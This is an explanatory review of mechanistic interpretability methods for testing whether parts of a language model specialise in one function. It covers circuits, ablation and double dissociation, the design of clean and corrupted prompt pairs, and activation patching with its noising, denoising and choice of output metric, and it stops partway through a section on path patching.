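# Testing for functional specialisation in language models with controlled datasets and causal interventions

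## What it means for part of a language model to have a function

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same network can choose the right verb ending, add two numbers and name the capital of France. Researchers want to know whether it uses different parts for these jobs or the same parts for all of them. Functional specialisation is the claim that a part of the model serves one ability and not others. To test it, researchers build pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, change the model's internal activations, and see which abilities remain. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Such study is necessary because engineers specify how a model learns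 but not what it learns. Specialisation also matters in practice, because removing or repairing one ability without disturbing the rest requires a part that serves that ability and little else.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which runs through all the model's layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

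Each layer has several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which add their outputs to the tokens' streams. An attention head takes information from one token's stream and adds it to another's. An MLP block works on one token's stream at a time, passing it through simple units called neurons. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

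*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses the example "The keys on the cabinet". After this text, a model that has mastered English subject-verb agreement gives "are" a higher logit than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Only attention heads can move the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the next word.

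The model's components are its attention heads and MLP blocks. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, so any component can influence any later one, even many layers on. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another. The graphs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 234 nodes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and up to 1,188 for Qwen3 4B, from Alibaba. When the nodes are single MLP neurons instead, the graphs have between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes.

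The idea of a circuit came from research on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the connections between neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found small groups of neurons whose weights they could read as an algorithm. In one such group, simple curve detectors feed into better ones. They called these groups circuits, and Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to small transformers. In work on language models, a circuit is now a small subgraph of the model's components, neurons or connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Hanna and colleagues require the smallest such subgraph and say it is usually no more than 5% of the model.

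Engineers build models out of attention heads, blocks and neurons, but a model's abilities need not divide along the same lines. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is polysemantic, so it would be wrong to say that it is "for" any one of these things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the same point about attention heads and parameters, which often don't correspond to any single role.

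### Five things a claim about function can mean

When a researcher reports that an attention head "does" subject-verb agreement, this could mean any of five things, from weakest to strongest: that the head responds to whether the subject is singular or plural, that agreement needs the head, that the head is enough for agreement, that it serves agreement in particular, or that it computes an operation the researcher can name. The stronger claims don't necessarily imply the weaker ones, so a part of the model can pass a more demanding test and fail an easier one.

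Saying that the head responds to an input means only that its activation differs between "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover a property from the activations, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. Barez and colleagues write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in models. But finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it, since the head's output may carry grammatical number even if no later part of the model uses it.

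Calling the head necessary is a causal claim that the model would get the verb wrong without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. As Hanna and colleagues point out, activations are seldom zero, so setting one to zero may put the rest of the model in an unusual state and lower accuracy even if the head didn't matter. Ablation can also miss a head's contribution when a second head can do the same work. Ablating either one alone doesn't lower accuracy, so both appear to do nothing. Neuroscientists call this problem degeneracy, meaning that different systems can produce the same behaviour. According to Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, brain mappers once hoped to find the necessary and sufficient regions for each task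 by combining lesion studies with brain scans, but gave up that hope because of degeneracy.

A part is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce that behaviour alone. To test this for a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and check that the model still gives "are" the higher probability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses activation patching, which tests sufficiency in a much weaker sense. A researcher replaces an internal activation with the activation from a run on another input, and if the output shifts, intervening on that part was sufficient to shift it. Intervening on other parts may work equally well, so the experiment doesn't establish that the part is *the* mechanism, which would require it to be both necessary and unique.

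None of this yet shows specialisation because, as Li and Subramani point out, a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. An early MLP block that all text processing depends on would be necessary for agreement, addition and translation, but knowing this would tell us almost nothing about how the model does any of them. Specificity is the further claim that removing the part harms agreement more than it harms other tasks. The neuroscience review *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* likewise treats both necessity and functional specificity as essential evidence for tying a brain area to a function.

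Even a part that is specific to one task may have the wrong label. Genon and colleagues separate a brain region's behavioural function, described with a psychological term such as "episodic memory", from its operation-function, the computation the region performs. Researchers have linked the hippocampus to episodic memory, spatial navigation, novelty detection, the imagining of scenes and creative thinking. Genon and colleagues suspect that one core operation underlies such varied functions and that no one observes it directly. Similarly, an attention head that seems specific to agreement might copy some property of an earlier noun, and agreement might be the only task in the test set that needs this copying.

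Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments to justify describing certain neurons in InceptionV1 as curve detectors. Images optimised to excite the neurons showed curves, and so did the natural photographs that excited them most. Artificial curves also excited them, but only near the expected orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron became less active and the detector for the next orientation became active. They could read a curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights, and the later neurons that used the output responded to circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. They still could not rule out that the neurons also respond to some other, rare stimulus. This is a high standard for naming an operation, and parts of it have no obvious counterpart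 in language, since a sentence cannot be rotated.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that part of a model can pass several tests for a function without having that function. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five selected attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. A probe could read task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. To test whether this head carried the instruction to add, Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying broad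 context from the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

### Why a single lesion proves little

Showing that a part is specific to one task requires comparing its effect on that task with its effect on another, and the standard design comes from the study of brain damage. For example, a model might score 95% on both subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. If ablating part A lowers the agreement score by 3 points and the addition score by 45, the result is called a single dissociation, and a researcher might conclude that part A does addition.

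But addition may be the more fragile task. Perhaps the model gets agreement right by a wide margin of logits and addition by a narrow one, so that damage almost anywhere in the model would ruin addition but not agreement. The equal starting scores do not rule this out, because accuracy does not measure the margin. If ablating a random part of the same size lowered agreement by 2 points and addition by 41, part A would have no special tie to arithmetic.

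Now suppose that the researcher also ablates part B and finds the reverse. The invented results are these:

| Part ablated | Drop in agreement accuracy | Drop in addition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | 3 points | 45 points |
| Part B | 38 points | 4 points |

In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to part B does the opposite. The textbook example in people is speech, where lesions in Broca's area impair production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair comprehension.

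Fragility can no longer explain the results. Suppose that both tasks draw on one shared resource, and that more of it never makes either task worse. The model scores 50% on addition without part A and 91% without part B, so it must have more of the resource when B is missing than when A is. But it scores 92% on agreement without part A and 57% without part B, so it must also have more of the resource when A is missing. These conclusions contradict each other, so we must reject the assumption of a single resource. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) use this argument for experiments on visual awareness in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, but it does not depend on vision.

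The argument does not require showing that a lesion left some ability completely untouched, which is very hard to establish. It still holds with drops of 3 and 4 points. However, people often conclude too much from it. The table does not show what part A computes, and inferring two self-contained modules from two resources requires assuming modularity, which, as *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes, has drawn extensive criticism.

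### Formal and functional competence

Much of the recent work takes its hypothesis about which abilities depend on different parts of a model from Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divides the skills behind language use into two kinds of competence.

Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language. It covers which sounds can make up a word (English could have "blick" but not "bnick"), how word parts combine, and how words form sentences. A speaker needs it to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and to know that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning, and keeping track of who and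 what is where in a story. Formal competence includes the meanings of words and how they combine, as well as grammar, while general knowledge about the things that words refer to belongs to functional competence.

When Mahowald and colleagues wrote, models' performance on the two competences differed visibly. Models produced fluent English, but GPT-3, which could add two-digit numbers, failed at three-digit ones. That contrast no longer holds. Hanna and colleagues already noted in 2025 that intensive later training had markedly improved models' reasoning. Better scores do not show whether the two competences occupy different parts of a model.

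The reason to expect a division of functions in a language model is that the human brain has one. Three of the brain's networks recur in later studies of models. The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Brain scans show that it responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code, listen to music or think about other people's beliefs. The multiple demand network is named for the many kinds of hard task that engage it, including logic, mathematics and code. Patients with more damage to this network tend to score lower on tests of fluid intelligence. The theory of mind network becomes active when someone works out what another person believes or intends, whether or not the task involves words. It also responds to sarcasm and indirect speech.

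The causal evidence comes from patients with brain damage. People with global aphasia lose nearly all language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and navigate complicated social situations. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know facts about the world, such as that pumpkins are typically orange, even when tested with pictures. Together, the two conditions show the same pattern as the invented table above.

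Not all neuroscientists accept this account. Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think it leans too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated. Even if the account is right about brains, it may not apply to transformers. Mahowald and colleagues speculated that models which master language use would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. Designers could build in this separation, or it could emerge in training. Hanna and colleagues predicted that, if it emerges in training, the circuits for different formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from those for functional tasks.

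## How controlled datasets isolate one function

To test whether grammar and reasoning use different circuits, researchers need prompts that isolate one ability at a time, which ordinary sentences don't do. To continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model must process English, identify the landmark and recall where it is. Ablating a component that contributes to any of these steps could make the answer wrong, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show what the component does. Researchers therefore run the model on pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in a single respect.

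In activation patching, the difference between the two prompts determines which function the experiment examines, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Suppose a researcher patches activations from another prompt into the run on "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "Il Colosseo è dentro", only the language differs, so the experiment locates the parts of the model that represent the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", the landmark differs instead, so the experiment locates the parts that represent the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

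Patching cannot detect components that process only what the two prompts have in common, even if those components are essential to the task. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will find components that handle the difference between the two people. It will miss a component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs and exchanging its activations changes nothing.

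### One sentence, three corruptions

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", since John is the giver. This task is called indirect object identification, or the name task. The usual score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

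A researcher can corrupt this sentence in at least three ways, and each changes something different:

| Corrupted sentence | Best answer | What stays the same | What patching can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | John | Both names and their order; one name occurs twice | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Alice** gave a drink to | Mary or John | The first clause and the grammar | Whether a name occurs twice |
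| When **John and Mary** went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Both names, the giver and the answer | Where each name stands |

Repeating Mary instead of John changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". If patching an activation between these sentences moves the output from one name towards the other, the activation carried information about which name is correct. But the correct answer also changes from the first name in the sentence to the second, so this pair cannot show whether the activation carried the name itself or its position. Patching between these sentences also cannot identify a component that detects only that some name occurs twice, because that is true of both sentences.

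Replacing the giver's name with Alice removes the repetition. Mary and John are now equally good answers, so Mary's lead over John should shrink towards zero rather than reverse. A component that detects the repetition will behave differently in the two runs, so patching can find it. The comparison is imperfect because a component that only encodes the giver's name will also differ.

Exchanging the first two names changes their positions but not the answer, so the pair of sentences can test whether a head's output marks the name to avoid by its position or by the word itself. In the original sentence, that name is "John", which comes second. If the output marks the position, patching it into the exchanged sentence, where "Mary" comes second, should lower the logit for "Mary". If it marks the word "John", the patch should have no effect. The test works only for activations from the second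 clause onwards, because a patch in the first clause also puts one name where the other should be.

Wang and colleagues used altered sentences to test whether the heads that respond to a repeated name pass on its position or its identity. When they patched in activations from sentences with different position information, the correct name's lead fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the later heads that use this output. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place produced less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared, rather than which name it was.

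A researcher who tries only one corruption can miss the most important heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the second "John", and patching found at most one of the three heads that copy the answer into the output. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, five of the six methods they tried found all three, but none of those methods found the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which the earlier corruption had mostly revealed. Both experiments used the same model and task but traced different information.

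### Rules for building the pairs

The model must solve both versions of a prompt. If it gets one wrong, it may not be carrying out the computation the researcher wants to find. In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda discarded every problem on which the model's top answer was wrong. When a corruption leaves no single correct answer, as in the Alice example, this requirement can apply only to the clean prompt.

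Tokens must also align, because patching normally copies an activation to the same position in another run. If the second clause began with a two-token name instead of a one-token name, every later word would shift by one position. An activation from the second half of the name would then be copied onto "gave". To avoid this, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, with both prompts in each pair having the same number of tokens but different answers.

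A one-token answer lets researchers read the result from the logits at a single step, but it restricts what they can ask. Large numbers often span several tokens, so Zhang and Nanda drew the numbers for addition and subtraction from 1 to 250, and those for multiplication from 1 to 23. In the greater-than task, another common test, a model must continue prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The task requires a model that splits 1741 into "17" and "41". In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) could use it on GPT-2 small but not on Meta's Llama-3-8B, which splits numbers differently.

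The prompts being compared should match in vocabulary and length, because a model may otherwise respond to those differences rather than the intended one. If "John" is a more common word than "Mary", a model may favour it in any sentence. Using each name equally often as giver and receiver cancels this out. Length has to be controlled separately. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the correct name again, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. To test whether the added length caused this, they also tried inserting a sentence that mentioned the giver again, and the error rate was only 0.4%. The errors therefore came from repeating the correct name, not from the added length.

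Templates should vary so that the model cannot succeed by a shortcut. In the original sentence about Mary and John, the answer is the second word. If every prompt had this form, a circuit that copied the second word would score perfectly without identifying the receiver. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects.

Finally, researchers should test a circuit on prompts that they didn't use to find it. A search through thousands of connections will pick out some that mattered only by chance on those prompts, and testing on the same prompts wouldn't reveal this. Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it.

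### Separating an ability from its wording

Even a well-matched pair may isolate a reaction to certain words rather than an ability. One remedy is to use invented words. In "The keys on the cabinet", the model may choose "are" partly because "keys" and "are" often appear together in its training data. In "The blicks on the cabinet", the noun has no such history with "are", and only its ending marks the plural. If the same heads matter for both sentences, they probably serve agreement rather than a memorised phrase. However, models usually split an invented word into several tokens, which makes the paired sentences harder to align.

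Random tokens remove meaning altogether. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of them and found that two heads from the name task still attended strongly to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. These heads evidently respond to repetition in general, not just to repeated names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task from earlier research in which all the sequences are meaningless, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to produce D.

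Another remedy is a crossed design, in which every ability occurs with every kind of wording. Suppose a researcher compares agreement prompts about household objects with factual prompts about countries. A component that responds to place names would look like a component for factual recall. Two further kinds of prompt remove the confusion. In this invented example, the expected answers are in brackets:

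| | Household words | Place names |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | The keys on the cabinet (are) | The maps of France (are) |
| **Factual recall** | A key is used to open a (lock) | The capital of France is (Paris) |

A controlled dataset can vary place names and factual recall independently, so that a prompt about a capital city involves both, two other prompts involve one each, and a fourth involves neither. If ablating a component harms only the two prompts with place names, the component handles place names. If it harms only the two factual prompts, the component supports factual recall regardless of subject. If it harms only the prompt about the capital, neither description fits. The same design works for arithmetic, because the same sum can be written in digits or in words.

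### Replacing words or adding noise

Good pairs take work to build. A quicker way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors for its key words, which destroys the information they carry without needing a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Their noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors.

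Noise and token replacement gave different results for where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of MLP blocks, five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the landmark's name. With noise, restoration worked best around layer 16, as earlier research had reported, but with token replacement that peak almost disappeared. Across layer groups of different sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

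The methods also found largely different heads in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. On the name task, noise made one early head appear to harm performance under two of the three metrics, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs with normal text, and checked this on 500 name-task prompts. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" swapped the two names' roles but kept this pattern. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of the heads that normally direct this attention. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted score and 1 is full recovery, this brought the score to 1.04 after token replacement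 but only 0.49 after noise.

They call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise. They recommend replacing tokens wherever suitable words exist, and using noise where they don't. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than usual, a model can sometimes still find the right answer, which means the corruption has failed.

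### Prompts of different lengths

Strict alignment of word positions rules out most natural text. "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "The Black Plague lasted from 1453 to 14" have the same structure, but the words after the subject are at different positions. The common workaround is to sum each connection's importance over all positions, which ignores where in the sentence it acts.

Haklay and colleagues showed that summing a connection's scores across positions loses information. The total can be near zero if the connection strongly helps at one position and strongly harms at another, and a connection that matters a little everywhere can outrank one that matters greatly at a single position. To measure the cancellation, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the name task in two ways, one that allows scores to cancel across positions and one that doesn't. The top 1% of connections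 differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied a single ranking method to different subsets of the data.

A dataset schema divides every prompt into the same ordered series of labelled spans. For example, "war" and "Black Plague" both become the span "Subject", even though they differ in length. The method estimates the importance of each connection between tokens, adds up the estimates for each pair of spans, and averages the totals over all prompts. It then chooses a circuit as if each span were a single position. To test this circuit on a prompt, it converts the spans back into that prompt's tokens.

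Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas. It drafted three schemas from different samples of the data, merged them, and then labelled the tokens of each prompt. In one version, the researchers also told it which tokens most affected the output of the model under study, which improved the schemas. For the greater-than task, the schema written without this information put all four digits of the first year into one span, while the schema written with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as human experts had done. This division matters because only the last two digits set the number to exceed.

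The resulting circuits were smaller but had the same faithfulness, which is the share of the model's task performance that a circuit keeps when everything outside it is corrupted. On the greater-than task, circuits that took account of position needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Schemas written with the extra information did about as well as those written by people, and slightly better on the name task in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because people had designed theirs with GPT-2 small in mind. A schema still requires every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order, so it cannot combine sentences with different structures. It is also an assumption about which words belong together, and there is no known general rule for choosing those groups correctly.

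### Testing a circuit on other prompts

A circuit that passes its tests on average may still fail on particular prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such failures in published circuits for the name task, the greater-than task and a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. For each circuit, they paired all 1,000 clean prompts with all 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. They compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

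The name-task circuit had an average divergence of 5.15 and a worst case of 14.64. This test was harsh because it could corrupt the place and the object as well as the names. For example, a clean prompt about a basketball and a house might be paired with a corrupted one about a drink and a garden. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this on the grounds that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't involve places or objects. They also report a milder test in which each pair had the same place and object. The average fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still 8.83. The greater-than circuit had much lower divergence, with an average of 0.08 and a worst case of 0.60.

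The failures on matched pairs look like ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model answers "Stephen", while the circuit confidently answers "Jacob". The ten worst matched pairs all came from a single template, in which two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere, and seven of them involved a kiss or a necklace. An average over all templates and objects would have hidden this pattern. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they have not tested this.

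Other researchers changed the structure of the prompts. According to the published explanation, the name-task circuit finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one. This procedure should fail if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, and for a harder version added a further sentence about Mary. GPT-2 small still favoured the correct name about 89% of the time with one extra sentence. The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain:

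| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness above 1 is a failure here, because a faithful circuit should share the model's difficulties. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way they had to test it, which was to replace the activations on every path outside the circuit with averages. The original circuit has paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary", because the original prompts have only one "Mary". The test therefore removed the information that "Mary" was repeated, so the circuit could suppress only "John".

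The researchers then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found had the same 26 heads as the original and all 110 of its connections, plus 10 more connections when the name Mary appeared twice and 20 more when it appeared three times. Their faithfulness was 0.765 and 0.778, respectively. The model therefore used the same heads on the new prompts, but the original circuit did not explain how it handled them.

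Circuits may vary even among prompts that fit the original task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. The method needs no corrupted version of the prompt. It works backwards from the answer to identify which earlier outputs cause each attention head to attend where it does. The circuits fell into clusters, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call prompt families. GPT-2 small had two families, one for prompts that name the receiver first and one for prompts that name the receiver second. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had many smaller families that followed the surface wording of the templates.

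In GPT-2 small, one head that copies the answer belongs to both families but receives very different input in each. When the receiver comes second, several earlier heads mark the receiver's name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the receiver comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. If they are right, a circuit found on a mixture of both orders would list the correct head but not show that it is directed in two different ways.

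The families alone are weaker evidence, because Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by how many connections and signals they share, not by whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another. Circuits that look different can still transfer well to one another's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they kept the copying task the same and varied only how common the tokens were.

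## How activation patching and its variants work

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes "The keys on the cabinet" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The key on the cabinet". In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual, using the patched value.

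The score is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The researcher patches the output of one attention head at the word "cabinet", and the score rises to 2.5. The recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

A recovery of 0% means the patch did not change the score, and 100% means it fully restored the clean score. Recovery can fall outside this range. For example, a patch that raised the score to 5 would have a recovery of 117%. The recoveries of different heads don't have to add up to 100%, because several heads may carry the same information.

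Researchers usually repeat the experiment for every component and word position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream and then moving to smaller parts. Two of the residual stream results are known in advance. Before the first layer, patching the stream at "key" must give 100%, because this is the same as replacing the word with "keys". After the last layer, patching the stream at "cabinet" must also give 100%, because the model's prediction comes from there. The results for the layers in between show when the information moves from "key" to "cabinet".

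In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda ran this kind of sweep on the name task in GPT-2 small. The information that determined the answer stayed at the giver's name in the second clause through the early layers, then moved directly to the last word around layers 7 and 8. The sweep did not show what the model did with the information, because the same pattern would appear whether attention heads moved the name itself or only the fact that it was repeated.

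### Noising and denoising

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ widely. Noising the head that had a recovery of 75% might lower the clean score only from 4 to 3, which is 17% of the gap.

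Two invented cases show why. In each, two heads can carry the information that "keys" is plural, and the score is 4 if the information gets through and −2 if it does not. The researcher patches one head at a time:

| How the heads work | Denoising one head | Noising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | −2 rises to 4 | 4 stays at 4 |
| The model needs both heads | −2 stays at −2 | 4 falls to −2 |

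When either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, denoising finds both, but noising one at a time finds neither because the other still carries the clean information. When the model needs both heads, denoising one does not restore the behaviour while the other remains corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. Patching the two heads together would reveal them in both cases. However, GPT-2 small has 144 heads and so 10,296 possible pairs, and a group of redundant heads may be larger than two.

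Denoising can also miss the early steps of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words.

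Redundancy is common in real models. On the name task, GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the answer mainly when the usual heads fail to. Researchers call this compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect. It is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it compensated for about 70% of the loss. The usual heads therefore still show an effect, but it understates their contribution.

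Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the problem is inherent in the measurement, because the effect of noising a component combines its own contribution with a term for how that contribution depends on the state of other components. On the name task, this extra term hid some components and inflated the measured effects of others.

In a follow-up, *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the distortion. Under ordinary noising, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14, so the backup heads looked more important than the heads they stand in for. The researchers then held some of the later components at their clean values during the patch, so that those components couldn't compensate, and averaged over different choices of components. With this change, the main heads scored 1.16 and the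 backup heads 0.60.

### What to put in place of an activation

Noising is a form of ablation that replaces an activation with its value from another input. Other forms replace it with zero or with its average over many prompts. Suppose one number in a head's output is 8 when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular.

Suppose an activation is 8 when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular, and we change it while the model processes a plural prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which neither kind of sentence produces. Later layers may depend on receiving at least 4, so the model could break for reasons unrelated to agreement. Mean ablation sets it to 6 if the prompts are evenly divided between singular and plural. That is closer to normal, but no sentence produces it, and a later component that separates 8 from 4 may respond oddly. Patching in the activation from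 a singular prompt sets it to 4, a value that does occur. But the rest of the model is still processing a plural subject, and no ordinary sentence would produce that combination.

The three methods also remove different things. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, and mean ablation removes whatever varies across the prompts. Patching from another prompt removes only what differs within the pair, so the choice of corrupted prompt is very important. For example, if a head's output is always 6, whatever the sentence, setting it to zero could ruin every prediction, while the other two methods would change nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using another prompt in most situations because it is more precise and tends to disturb the model less.

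### How to measure the change in output

Accuracy is the most familiar measure but often the least useful for finding components. Most components contribute a little, and accuracy changes only when the model's top answer does. Probability changes continuously, but the same contribution can look large or small depending on where it starts. The table supposes that a patch adds 2 to the logit difference and that "are" and "is" are the only possible answers:

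| Logit difference | Probability of "are" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 0.7% to 4.7% | "is" both times |
| −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | changes to "are" |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | "are" both times |

The contribution is the same in each row, but measured by probability, it looks more than ten times as large in the second row as in the first. Accuracy does not change in two of the three rows. The logit difference suits transformers better because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of the final stream. It also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both answers' logits equally, such as one that favours verbs in general.

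The logit difference can overstate recovery, though. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favours "is", so a patch that merely damages the model may make the two answers equally likely. The score would then rise from −2 to 0, which counts as 33% recovery although the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also checking the logits of the individual answers and using several measures at once. Accuracy is a reasonable choice for testing whether a finished circuit gets the right answer. KL divergence suits tasks with no obvious pair of answers because it covers all of the model's predictions, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

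### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component, which can make it unclear how the head affects the answer. Suppose head A carries plural information to the word "cabinet", and a later MLP block, B, reads it. B might turn this information into a higher logit for "are", or A might raise that logit directly, with B only strengthening or weakening the effect. Patching A changes the score in both cases.

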